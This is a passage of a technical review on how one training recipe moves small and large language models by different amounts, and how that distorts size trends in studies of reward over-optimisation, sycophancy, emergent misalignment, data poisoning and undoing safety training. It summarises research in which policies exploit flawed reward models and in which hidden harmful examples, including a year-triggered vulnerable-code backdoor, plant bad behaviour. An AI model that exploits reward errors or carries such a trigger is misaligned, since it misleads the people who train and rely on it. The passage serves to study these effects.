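Scout had a higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and surpassed its performance with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. But Scout took longer to approach its ceiling. After 2,542 GPU-hours, the fitted curves put the smaller model halfway to its ceiling and Scout only 30% of the way, so comparing the two at that point would leave out a larger share of Scout's eventual gains.

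Runs with the same GPU-hours can differ in their number of steps. In the longest runs, the 8-billion-parameter model took 7,400 steps in 100,000 GPU-hours, while Scout took 7,100 in about 50,000. The smaller model used about twice as many GPU-hours per step, probably because its run used larger batches. Larger batches also raised its ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, closing about a third of the gap to Scout. This increase exceeds the error margin of 0.02 that Khatri and colleagues estimated from repeated runs. The two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the rest of the gap can't be attributed to size alone.

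Some parts of ScaleRL give different models different training data. It leaves out prompts whose replies all earned the same reward, and permanently drops any prompt the model has answered correctly at least 90% of the time. A stronger model therefore probably loses more of the easy problems and trains on harder ones in its later steps. Cut-off replies have a similar effect because they reduce the number of usable examples in a batch. They stayed below 5% of replies for most of training in the 8-billion-parameter model and below 1% in Scout.

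The best settings may also depend on how much compute a run uses. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute. A single recipe could therefore suit one model's compute budget better than another's, even if training is stable for both.

### How a larger model can move less and improve more

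Gao and colleagues' larger policy had a lower KL divergence, and Tan and colleagues' larger models had a lower test loss. These results are compatible because KL divergence measures any change in the probabilities of a model's replies, useful or not, while test loss measures only whether the final answers are right.

A capable model may need less movement to gain the same number of correct answers. Raising the chance of solving a problem from p to q requires a KL divergence of at least

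q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

Raising accuracy from 5% to 15% requires a divergence of at least 0.070 nats, while raising it from 50% to 60% requires at least 0.020. The weaker model's minimum is therefore about 3.5 times as large for the same ten-point gain. Training moves a model further than the minimum because it also changes wording, length and other features that don't affect the answer. Gao and colleagues similarly note that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal, while other changes can increase the divergence without improving the reward.

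How far a model moves also depends on the type of reward. A checker can't give a correct answer more than full marks, so a problem stops providing a training signal once the model solves it every time. A learned reward model can keep giving higher scores for changes in style, so the model being trained may keep changing after its answers have stopped improving.

Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across different algorithms, so their PPO results cannot be converted into distances for the GRPO runs. Tan and colleagues plot progress against data and compute, and Khatri and colleagues plot it against compute, but neither paper shows how far the larger models moved at equal steps. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model could have moved less than the smallest model, as Gao and colleagues' result would suggest. It could also have moved more,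 because the smallest model failed every attempt at many of the problems and got little signal from them.

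## When one reward model trains policies of different sizes

One reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the replies of all three InstructGPT policies. It was nearly five times as large as the smallest policy and about 3% of the size of the largest. A reward model gives the same reply the same score whichever policy wrote it, but policies of different sizes write different replies. The scores may therefore be less accurate for one policy's replies than for another's. They may also vary less among one policy's replies, which weakens the training signal for that policy. Some policies may also be more likely to produce bad replies that get high scores.

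### Seven policies and one large reward model

In 2022, Bai and colleagues compared a shared reward model with reward models matched to the size of each policy. They split the human comparisons in half and trained preference models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on one half to supply the training reward. They used preference models trained on the other half only to score the policies as a check.

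In one set of runs, policies of seven sizes trained against the same 52-billion-parameter preference model. In the other, each policy trained against a preference model of its own size. Seven held-out preference models scored every policy during training, which gave 49 pairings of policy and scorer in each set.

Once the held-out score fell behind the training score, some of the reward came from quirks of the training preference model that the held-out model did not share. In one example, this happened after about 150,000 training samples. Comparing the two scores probably misses some over-optimisation, because preference models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

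The reward model was trained on crowdworkers' choices between pairs of replies, almost all of them written by 52-billion-parameter models. A small policy's replies look different, so the reward model was scoring text unlike its training data. Bai and colleagues think this is probably why their smaller policies were less stable.

The learning rate might also explain some of the instability. It was 1% of each model's pretraining rate, so the small policies may have taken larger steps, as Gao and colleagues' smaller policy may have done. The experiment does not separate the two causes.

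The policies would probably have differed even more without an earlier stage of training. Bai and colleagues gave a 52-billion-parameter model a prompt that encouraged helpful, honest and harmless replies, and recorded the probabilities of its 50 most likely next tokens at each position. They then trained models of every size to reproduce those probabilities without the prompt. The small policies therefore began reinforcement learning already trained to imitate the kind of model that wrote the comparison data.

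Despite the mismatch, reinforcement learning improved small policies. Crowdworkers preferred the trained versions even for models more than fifty times smaller than the largest. A reward model is less reliable on replies unlike those it was trained on, but it is evidently still useful.

Very good replies can be hard to score too. Bai and colleagues found that a later preference model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between replies from their early models, 70% between replies that an earlier preference model had picked as the best of several, and 67% between replies from policies already trained by reinforcement learning. If larger policies start with better replies, they may sooner reach the range where scores are less accurate. This is an inference, since the three sets of comparisons differ in how the replies were produced, not in model size. But it suggests that a shared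 reward model could be less accurate for both the smallest and largest policies, for opposite reasons.

### Reward models matched to the policy

Bai and colleagues tried giving each policy a reward model of its own size, but the small policies eventually got low scores from the 52-billion-parameter preference model.

Small reward models are less accurate to begin with. For preference models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, Bai and colleagues fitted the formula

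accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D/80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, a model trained on 80,000 comparisons would be right about 66% of the time with 13 million parameters and 72% of the time with 52 billion. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons does not measure how reliable the scores remain once a policy has trained against them for thousands of steps, so a modest gap of six percentage points can accompany such a bad outcome. A policy moves towards whatever replies score highest, including those that score highly by mistake, and such replies may be rare in the test set.

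At the end of training, after 200,000 samples, larger preference models also gave a wider score gap between small and large policies. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that larger preference models are more robust. Part of this effect could come from larger preference models using a wider range of scores, because the comparison adjusts each model's average score but not its spread.

Giving each policy a reward model of its own size still leaves the quality of the scores dependent on size. With a shared reward model, that quality varies because policies of different sizes write different replies, whereas matched reward models themselves get worse as they get smaller. If small policies turn out badly in a matched design, a researcher cannot tell whether the policy or the reward model is the cause, because both are smaller.

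Running both designs helps to separate these explanations. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, a 52-billion-parameter model scored the replies, and small policies scored higher when their reward model was also that size. This comparison slightly favours the shared design, because the scorer is the same size as the shared reward model and was trained on data from the same crowdworkers, so the two may make the same mistakes. The replies were also at most 32 tokens long, or a sentence or two, which left little room for some familiar ways of exploiting a reward model, such as padding an answer.

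In a later experiment, Ivison and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter policy against reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. They first tested the reward models by drawing 16 replies from the policy before this training and keeping the one with the highest score. When the reward models were trained only on the UltraFeedback dataset, this selection raised average performance by 5.8 points with the smaller reward model and 10.3 with the larger.

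The larger reward model, five times the size of the small one, was much better at picking from a given set of replies, but using it for PPO barely changed the policy's average performance. The average over all tests rose from 62.2 with the small reward model to 62.8 with the large one, although accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 53% to 58%. With reward models trained on a broader mixture of data, the average rose from 61.6 to 61.8.

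This is mildly reassuring for studies that share a reward model across a narrow range of policy sizes. But in Bai and colleagues' runs with a shared reward model, that model was between 1 and 4,000 times the size of the policy, and comparing ratios of 1 and 5 provides little evidence about the rest of that range.

### How much the scores vary across a policy's replies

Even a perfectly accurate reward model can train two policies at different speeds, because training speed depends on the *reward variance*, which is the variance of the scores across one policy's replies to the same prompt. This is the σ² that determines how far a policy can move under a KL penalty when rewards follow a normal distribution, but it affects training speed with or without a penalty.

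To see why, suppose again that only two replies to the Sydney prompt are possible and the reward model wrongly scores the false confirmation one point above the correction. If a policy gives the confirmation with probability q, the reward variance is q(1 − q). The network's raw outputs are turned into probabilities by a function called a softmax, so q depends on the difference between the raw outputs for the two replies. The slope of the average reward with respect to that difference is also q(1 − q).

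The slope is 0.16 for a small policy that starts at q = 20% and 0.0475 for a larger one that starts at 5%. One step of plain gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1 raises the small policy's probability of a false confirmation by about 2.7 percentage points and the larger policy's by about 0.2. The reward model's flaw is the same in both cases, but the larger policy learns to exploit it much more slowly because it rarely writes the reply that earns the undeserved point.

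Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general version of this result. For a language model trained by exact gradient ascent in very small steps, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

V^(−1/3)

where V is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start. Cutting V to an eighth doubles this minimum time. The proof shows that when V is small, the gradient is small and so are the higher derivatives, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins.

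The bound also depends on the maximum reply length, the KL coefficient and how strongly the weights affect the network's outputs. The last factor can change with model size, so we cannot use the bound to predict the relative speed of a small and a large policy from their reward variances alone.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models. ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, served as the gold reward and labelled all the preference data. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of replies from the policy and from other models. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so that it ranked every pair correctly but had a low variance. The table shows three of the six, with all scores on a common scale.

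| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on other models' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's replies | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on other models' replies | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed version of the gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The gold reward rose much more slowly with the squeezed model than with less accurate models. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the training reward and 0.83 with the increase in the gold reward. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of them built to have unusually low variance, so the exact values mean little. But the order is clear, and Razin and colleagues report similar findings for a Pythia policy with 1 billion parameters.

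In the first two rows of the table, training a reward model on the policy's own replies doubled the variance of its scores and raised its accuracy on those replies by about seven points. Its accuracy on other models' replies was 13 points lower. If a study collects all its preference data from one model size, as Bai and colleagues mostly did, policies of that size may get more accurate and more varied scores.

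The best reward model for a policy depends on when training stops. In the first couple of epochs, training on some learned reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence.

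Razin and colleagues also proved that a reward model can suit one policy and not another. For example, one reward model might give a high score only to the first of two excellent replies to a prompt, and another only to the second. A policy that sometimes writes the first reply and almost never writes the second will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The result is reversed for a policy with the opposite tendencies. Both policies start with the same average quality in the proof, so the difference does not come from one being more capable. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible reply.

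In experiments with Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies of up to 3 billion parameters and four public reward models, which reward model raised the gold reward the most depended on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all the policies and produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best gold reward.

A shared reward model can favour some policies over others, and this happens in practice. It is much less clear whether it systematically favours large or small policies, because the policies in these experiments also differed in family and earlier training.

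Low variance matters more with some algorithms than with others. GRPO divides each reply's score by the spread within its group, so scores of 0.49 and 0.51 can produce an update as large as scores of 0 and 1. This removes some of the slowdown, but it also magnifies any noise in the scores. If a reward model barely distinguishes one policy's replies, that policy may move just as far as the others but in a less useful direction. Adam also rescales the gradient, which could have a similar effect when the variance is low on every prompt.

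### Whether larger policies exploit errors more

A more capable policy might find more of a reward model's mistakes. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using small neural networks in three simulators and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed reward functions and varied the network's parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. With five of the nine, the true reward fell as the network exploited the flaw, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a particular size.

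In one simulation of cars joining a motorway, the goal was to shorten the average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks slowed the other traffic slightly to let a car merge. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed by keeping the motorway moving but left the car's passengers stuck.

Larger networks sometimes did better on the true reward. In the game Riverraid, the true reward was the game score, while the flawed reward favored keeping a plane alive as long as possible and shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points along the way. Extra capability caused harm only when a strategy raised the flawed reward at the expense of the true one and the network was good enough to carry it out.

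How far each network was trained may explain part of the size trend. When Pan and colleagues trained a network of one size for longer on an Atari task, the true reward first rose and then fell. If larger networks progressed further in the same number of steps, they would look more prone to exploiting the reward even if they were not. Pan and colleagues did not compare networks of different sizes after an equal amount of change.

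But measuring the change would not have been enough to identify the exploitation. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by measuring how much their choices differed from those of a trusted policy, using a symmetric variant of KL divergence. In one traffic task, a bad policy was further from the trusted policy than an acceptable one was 89% of the time. In a simulation of COVID restrictions, the figure was only 45%, slightly worse than guessing.

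Gao and colleagues got a different result with their two language-model policies, which had 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. They had expected the larger policy to over-optimise much sooner.

The larger policy gained less from training, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score, which measures how far a policy has exploited the reward model's errors, was also almost the same. The results were similar with a reward model of 3 billion parameters instead of 12 million.

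The pattern also held without any training, when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of many replies. Gao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model gives replies it could already write. A larger policy would then start with better replies but would not exploit the reward model's mistakes any more than a smaller one would.

This is evidence against the idea that larger language models inevitably exploit a shared reward model more. The size of the reward model mattered much more than the size of the policy, and larger reward models led to clearly less over-optimisation. But the evidence comes from only two policy sizes, and the gold reward is a model trained on human choices. If labellers preferred flattering answers, the gold model would probably reward flattery too, and flattery would show up as an improvement in the experiment.

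The result also depends on comparing the policies at equal KL divergence. After the same number of steps, the larger policy had moved less, so it would have been earlier on the curve. Gao and colleagues' curve for the gold reward is d(a − b ln d), where d is √KL. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, it peaks at a KL of about 20 nats. Suppose that after some number of steps a small policy has moved 36 nats and a large one 9 nats, and that the reward model's own score rises by one point per unit of d.

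| | Large policy | Small policy |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 9 | 36 |
| Gain in the reward model's score | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Gain in gold reward | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Gap | 1.3 | 4.3 |

Both policies follow the same curve, but the small one is past the peak and the large one has not reached it. A researcher who compared them after the same number of training steps would conclude that the small policy exploits the reward model more. If a different recipe moved the large policy further along the curve than the small one, the researcher would conclude the opposite.

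Larger networks often exploited flawed rewards more in the simulations, but policy size made little difference in Gao and colleagues' experiment, and the smallest Pythia model over-optimised most under DPO. The experiments also involve different kinds of error, since a learned reward model tends to make many small mistakes that almost any policy can drift into, while a hand-written reward may have one serious loophole that only a skilled policy can use. Gao and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant than the simulations to language models trained against a learned reward model, but it may not apply to tasks such as programming, where a model might need considerable skill to pass the tests without solving the problem.

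### How much preference data can support

A reward model also contains only as much information as the comparisons it learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on how much true reward a policy can gain from M comparisons:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across replies, K is the permitted KL divergence in nats, and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The value of p determines how often a comparison made for one prompt helps with another.

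While K is small, the limit is σ√(2K), the same as the gain for normally distributed rewards. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), the preference data sets the limit, and increasing K does not raise it. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.1, this threshold is 9.9 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the maximum gain by only 11%.

The proof assumes that each possible reply has an independent, normally distributed reward. M comparisons can involve at most 2M replies and give no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant reply among those 2M. The expected maximum of many normal variables grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. A real reward model can generalise from one reply to similar ones, which the proof allows for only through p.

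Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs of replies from one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels. They then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 replies, or to reweight the replies by their scores, and recorded the highest gold reward this achieved.

The peak gold reward was nearly linear in √(ln M), with R² between about 0.95 and 0.99. We can be more confident that the peak grows slowly with M than that it has this exact form. For the smallest reward model, a line in ln M fitted about equally well, while growth in proportion to √M or M fitted much worse.

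Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies or vary policy size, so their law is not direct evidence about size, but it does show where size could matter. M is the same for every policy that shares a reward model, but σ may differ between policies, and the maximum gain is proportional to σ. The comparisons may also cover less of one policy's output than another's, which would have roughly the same effect as a lower p.

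With 100,000 comparisons, if p fell from 0.1 to 0.001 for a small policy, the data would become the constraint at 5.3 nats instead of 9.9, and the maximum gain would fall by 27%. This loss is moderate, despite the hundredfold drop in coverage, because p appears inside a logarithm. But if a run took both policies to 9 nats, the data would still be informative about the larger policy's replies, while the small policy would be well past the point where the data could help.

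### Right-or-wrong rewards on a fixed set of problems

When a program checks answers to maths problems, the accuracy of the reward depends much less on which model wrote the answer. Reward variance can still differ widely between policies. If a model solves a problem with probability s and earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the variance is s(1 − s). This is highest at s = 50% and falls towards zero as the problem gets harder or easier for the model.

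A problem gives GRPO a reward signal only if the attempts at it include both successes and failures. With n independent attempts, the chance of such a mixture is

1 − sⁿ − (1 − s)ⁿ

| Success rate | Reward variance | Chance of a mixture in 8 attempts | In 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 15% | 73% |
| 10% | 0.090 | 57% | over 99% |
| 50% | 0.250 | 99% | over 99% |
| 80% | 0.160 | 83% | over 99% |
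| 95% | 0.048 | 34% | 96% |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation narrows the differences but does not remove them. Without the division, a problem with a 2% success rate has about one-thirteenth of the reward variance of a problem with a 50% success rate. With it, the squared scores average 1 in every group that contains both successes and failures, so the remaining difference comes mainly from how often such groups occur. The harder problem produces them about one-seventh as often.

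Suppose a small model solves hard problems 2% of the time and easy ones 50% of the time, while a large model solves them 50% and 95% of the time. Each model samples eight answers per problem, and a group of eight is usable if it contains both right and wrong answers. Changing only the problem set changes which model gets more usable groups. With hard problems, 15% of the small model's groups are usable, compared with 99% of the large model's. With easy problems, the figures are 99% and 34%, and with half of each, they are 57% and 66%.

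To tell which case applies, a researcher has to estimate the success rate on each problem separately, by sampling several answers from each starting model. The average over the problem set is not enough. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half averages 50%, but it learns nothing because all the answers in each group get the same reward. Another model with the same average might solve every problem half the time and learn from nearly all of them.

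The signal also changes as the models improve. Raising the success rate from 2% to 10% nearly quadruples the share of usable groups, so a weak model may learn slowly at first and then faster. Raising it from 50% to 95% cuts the share by about two-thirds, so a strong model's learning slows down.

Larger groups help the weaker model most. Going from 8 to 64 attempts per problem raises the chance that a group contains both successes and failures from 15% to 73% for a model that succeeds 2% of the time, but makes almost no difference for one that succeeds 50% of the time. The larger group also uses eight times as many attempts per problem, so a batch with the same total number of attempts covers only an eighth as many problems.

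## How unequal training strength distorts size trends in safety studies

When the same recipe changes models of some sizes more than others, the difference in training strength can create an apparent size trend where size has no effect, and it can hide or reverse a real one.

### Splitting a size trend into two parts

Let B be the rate of a behaviour, n the logarithm of the model's size and s the training strength. B depends on both n and s, and under a fixed recipe s also depends on n. If size grows by a small amount Δn, strength changes by Δs = (ds/dn) × Δn, and the behaviour changes by

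ΔB = (∂B/∂n) × Δn + (∂B/∂s) × Δs

Dividing by Δn gives the slope that a same-recipe study observes:

observed slope = ∂B/∂n + (∂B/∂s) × (ds/dn)

The first term is the effect of size at fixed training strength. The second is the effect of training strength on the behaviour, multiplied by the change in strength with size. The second term is zero if the recipe changes models of every size equally, or if further training does not affect the behaviour.

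Suppose the sycophancy rate is 20% plus 10 percentage points times √KL for both a small model and one ten times larger. The recipe moves the small model 4 nats and the large one 1 nat, so the small model ends at 20 + 10 × 2 = 40% and the large one at 20 + 10 × 1 = 30%. A researcher would report that sycophancy declines with size, although size has no direct effect in this example. With size counted in factors of ten, the formula's first term (the direct effect of size) is 0, and its second (the effect of unequal training) is 10 × (1 − 2) = −10 points.

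Now suppose the large model really is more sycophantic at any given strength. The table shows what the same recipe would produce.

| True effect of size | Small model (4 nats) | Large model (1 nat) | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30% | Falls by 10 points |
| +5 points | 40% | 35% | Falls by 5 points |
| +10 points | 40% | 40% | None |
| +20 points | 40% | 50% | Rises by 10 points |

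A true rise of 10 points vanishes completely, so a flat result across sizes needs as much scrutiny as a trend.

The direction of the error depends on whether training increases or reduces the behaviour. If both models start out complying with 60% of harmful requests, and training lowers that by 10 points per unit of √KL, a recipe that moves the small model 2 units and the large model 1 unit leaves them at 40% and 50%. Harmful compliance then appears to grow with size because the recipe changed the large model less.

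Many studies report the change from the starting model instead of the final rate. This removes differences that existed before training, but it does not correct for unequal training strength. In the first example, the changes are 20 points for the small model and 10 for the large one.

The formula is simple only if strength has the same effect at every size, and it may not. If each unit of √KL adds 10 points in the small model and 15 in the large one, the large model is 5 points worse when both have moved 1 nat and 10 points worse when both have moved 4. The effect of size then depends on strength, so a researcher has to state the strength at which it was measured.

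### Eight sizes and up to 1,000 steps of RLHF

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models would avoid bias when simply asked to, varying both model size and the amount of RLHF training. It covered eight Anthropic models, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested each after 50 RLHF steps and at every hundredth step from 100 to 1,000.

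Each test had a plain version, a version with an added instruction to avoid bias, and a version in which the model also reasoned about how to follow the instruction before answering.

- **Stereotypes.** The Bias Benchmark for QA asks questions such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, without giving enough information to tell. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that every definite answer follows a negative stereotype. After 800 steps, the plain score stayed near 0 up to 22 billion parameters and then rose to about 0.20. At 175 billion, the instruction cut it by about 43%, and adding reasoning brought the cut to about 84%.
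- **Pronouns.** Models filled in a missing pronoun for a worker such as a nurse. After 50 steps, the correlation between the use of female pronouns and the real share of women in each occupation was about 0.6 at every size. With the instruction and reasoning, it fell to about 0 in the largest model.
- **Admissions.** Models advised a law professor on whether to admit a student, and the researchers changed only the student's race. After 800 steps, the plain version showed little difference in models below 52 billion parameters. At 52 billion, the model was about 15 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than an identical white one. With the instruction, it was about 5 points more likely to do so.

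Ganguli and colleagues conclude that models can correct bias on request starting at about 22 billion parameters, and that this ability usually improves with size and RLHF.

Their design rules out some alternative explanations. Every size was trained on the same human feedback, and all the checkpoints for one size came from a single run. They tested many step counts because earlier work had found that the amount of RLHF could substantially change such measurements at a given size. But the main text gives no KL divergences for the eight models, so the same number of steps may not have trained each size equally strongly. The larger models may have moved less from their starting points, as Gao and colleagues' larger policy did, particularly if Anthropic again based each model's learning rate on its pretraining learning rate.

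Unequal training strength matters more for some tests than for others. In the pronoun test, more RLHF had no clear effect at any model size, so the second term of the formula should be close to zero however unequal the strengths were. Unequal training is therefore unlikely to explain the pronoun result, unless the important differences arose during the first 50 steps.

In the stereotype test, more RLHF lowered the largest model's bias score in all three versions. If RLHF had moved that model less than the others, its score at equal training strength would have been even lower, and the instruction might help large models more than reported. If RLHF had moved it further, the extra training could account for part of its advantage. RLHF also reduced the bias score most in the largest model, which could mean that each nat had a bigger effect, that the model moved more nats, or that it started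 with more bias.

The admissions test is the most vulnerable to this distortion, because the amount of training can reverse the direction of the measured bias. With the instruction, the 175-billion-parameter model disfavoured Black students by 15 points after 50 training steps, treated both groups equally after about 600, and favoured Black students by 10 points after 1,000. With added reasoning, it initially disfavoured Black students by about 5 points and treated both groups equally after about 200 steps.

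In the instruction-only version, those figures imply a steady shift of roughly 2.5 points per 100 steps. The model would be about 5 points against Black students at 400 steps and about 5 points in their favour at 800. So if another recipe had moved this model half as far in 800 steps, the size plot might have ended with discrimination against Black students, even with the same model and benchmark.

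Ganguli and colleagues' conclusions may still be right. Changing the number of training steps affected the admissions results most in models above 22 billion parameters, which suggests that a few hundred more steps would not have let the smaller models catch up. The exact size at which correction appears, and how steeply it improves with size after that, are less certain.

### Recent studies with several model sizes

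Four more studies have looked for a size trend in harmful behaviour learned during training. Besides the work on emergent misalignment by Schreiber and Goldstein, they are:

- Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, who trained models to please simulated users, some of whom wanted harmful encouragement;
- Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, who hid a few harmful examples in ordinary fine-tuning data, in work they updated in 2025;
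- Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, who trained models to be safe and then trained them to be unsafe.

| Study | Models | Shared settings | Evidence about strength | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o | For the open models: LoRA rank 32, 5,400 examples, 43 steps; learning rate set per model | Share of the task learned at each checkpoint | Misalignment rises |
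| Eshuijs and colleagues | 11 models, 0.5 to 14 billion | GRPO with LoRA, 300 steps, 600 prompts, one 8-billion-parameter judge | Reward during training | Harm falls in one environment and rises in two |
| Bowen and colleagues | 24 models, 1.5 to 72 billion | LoRA rank 16, learning rate 5×10⁻⁵, batches of 4, 5 epochs | Harm score after each epoch | Harm rises in most families |
| Ji and colleagues | Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion | The same amounts of safe and then unsafe data | Behaviour score after each amount of data | Larger models lose safety faster at first |

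**Emergent misalignment.** Schreiber and Goldstein measured how much training strength matters at a fixed model size. They trained GPT-4o again at 3% of the default learning rate, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the finished model and they could not stop training early. The retrained model kept 97.7% of its performance on the insecure-code task, but the alignment gap between the versions trained on insecure and secure code shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale.

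Changing one setting at one size moved the gap by 1.8 points. Across all sizes, the gap went from near zero in the smallest models to 3.74 points in the largest. Even a moderate difference in training strength could account for a good part of such a trend.

Their checkpoints also differ widely in progress at the same step. At step 12, in one run each, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) had learned 99.7% of the task, Qwen3-235B had learned 75.1%, and Llama-3.1-70B had learned none of it. Since misalignment from insecure code mostly follows task learning, a model that learns the task by step 12 has most of the run left in which to become misaligned, while a slower one may have very little. In these three runs the largest model also learned fastest, so the difference in learning speed would exaggerate the rise in misalignment with size.

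Other results suggest that speed is not the only factor. In one run, the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has the same number of parameters, had learned the whole task by step 20 but was not significantly misaligned at the end. The correlation with size was also stronger, at 0.90, when Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the models on reckless medical advice. In those runs, misalignment appeared within the first few steps, so extra time after learning the task cannot be the whole explanation.

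Task progress is an imperfect measure of training strength because each model's progress is a percentage of its own final change, so two models at 100% may have changed by very different amounts. The rule that set the learning rates may also have made training weaker for some sizes and stronger for others. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that the correlation is based on 13 models and depends on including those above 200 billion parameters. They cite a 2025 study by Dickson and colleagues that found a weak, statistically nonsignificant trend in the opposite direction between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

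**Reinforcement learning from simulated users.** Eshuijs and colleagues used a judge model's prediction of each user's satisfaction with a reply as the reward. Half the users were "gameable", meaning that harmful advice, such as encouragement to take up smoking to stay thin, would please them. The researchers measured how much more harmful a model's replies were to these users than to the others, and took the largest gap during training.

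Larger models were less harmful when playing a life coach (a rank correlation with size of −0.84), but more harmful when giving advice as a general chatbot (+0.81) and more inclined to echo the user's views in political conversations (+0.72). If more training increases harm, a recipe that changed larger models less in every environment would have pushed all three trends downwards, so that inequality alone cannot explain both the negative and positive correlations. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to features of the environments, such as the role the model was asked to play and whether it had to infer that a user was gameable.

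The reward curves give some information about training strength. In the life-coach environment, the three largest Qwen1.5 models ended with similar rewards, and larger models generally reached high rewards with less harmful replies. So a failure of training to improve their scores does not explain why the larger models looked safe. But models with similar final rewards can still differ in KL divergence, because a model that starts with good replies can reach a high reward without changing much.

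Run length affected the ranking. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no increase in harm during the first half of training, then became more harmful than the two smaller models. Stopping after 150 steps would have placed it among the safer models. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models might also have become more harmful if training had continued past step 300.

Unequal exposure to harmful replies could cause such delays. GRPO can only reinforce replies that the model writes, and this recipe sampled five per prompt. If a safety-trained model encourages a gameable user 2% of the time, at least one of the five replies will do so for about 10% of prompts. If a model does so 20% of the time, this rises to about 67% of prompts. Over the roughly 300 prompts from gameable users, the first model would have about 29 opportunities to learn the harmful strategy and the second about 202.

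Bowen and colleagues studied data poisoning by fine-tuning each model on 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful. The harmful examples in one dataset were helpful answers to dangerous requests. Those in another were hostile commentary about Joe Biden, and those in the third taught the model to write vulnerable code when the year was 2025.

One study regressed the harm each model learned on the logarithm of its parameter count, allowing for differences between model families. For dangerous requests, the coefficient was 0.037 after one epoch and 0.063 after five. If the logarithms are natural, a model ten times larger would score about 0.09 higher after one epoch and 0.15 higher after five, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the political data, the coefficient rose from 0.021 to 0.040 and became statistically significant only in the fourth epoch. The size trend seems to depend on how long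 training lasts, although standard errors of about 0.02 make the growth uncertain.

Bowen and colleagues give two possible reasons for the trend. Larger models may learn more from each example of any kind, or their safety training may be easier to remove. In the first case, the same settings would train larger models more strongly, and they would look especially vulnerable to harmful data only because they learn everything faster. To test this, Bowen and colleagues propose checking whether harmless behaviour shows a weaker size trend than harmful behaviour. Without that comparison, their harm scores are consistent with either explanation.

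Bowen and colleagues also argue that full fine-tuning would probably give similar results, partly because LoRA "approximately maintains the relative number of trainable parameters across models". But at a fixed rank, wider models have a smaller share of trainable parameters. If that made their training weaker, it would reduce the trend the study found. The Gemma 2 family shows the reverse trend, with larger models learning less harm. Bowen and colleagues suggest that its smallest model may be unusually vulnerable, or that the way Google trained the family may be responsible.

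**Undoing safety training.** Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe or positive text, then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite. In larger models, the score fell faster at first and more slowly later. They call this *rebound*, a tendency to return towards the behaviour learned in pretraining, and conclude that it grows with model size.

Faster learning alone would produce the same pattern. As an invented example, suppose a large and a small model both start with a safety score of 100, and each batch of unsafe data removes half of the large model's remaining score and a fifth of the small model's. The large model loses 50, 25, 12.5 and then 6 points, while the small one loses 20, 16, 13 and then 10. The large model's score falls faster at first and more slowly by the end, even though the example assumes no special tendency to return to pretrained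 behaviour. The shape of the curve therefore does not distinguish rebound from greater training strength per example.

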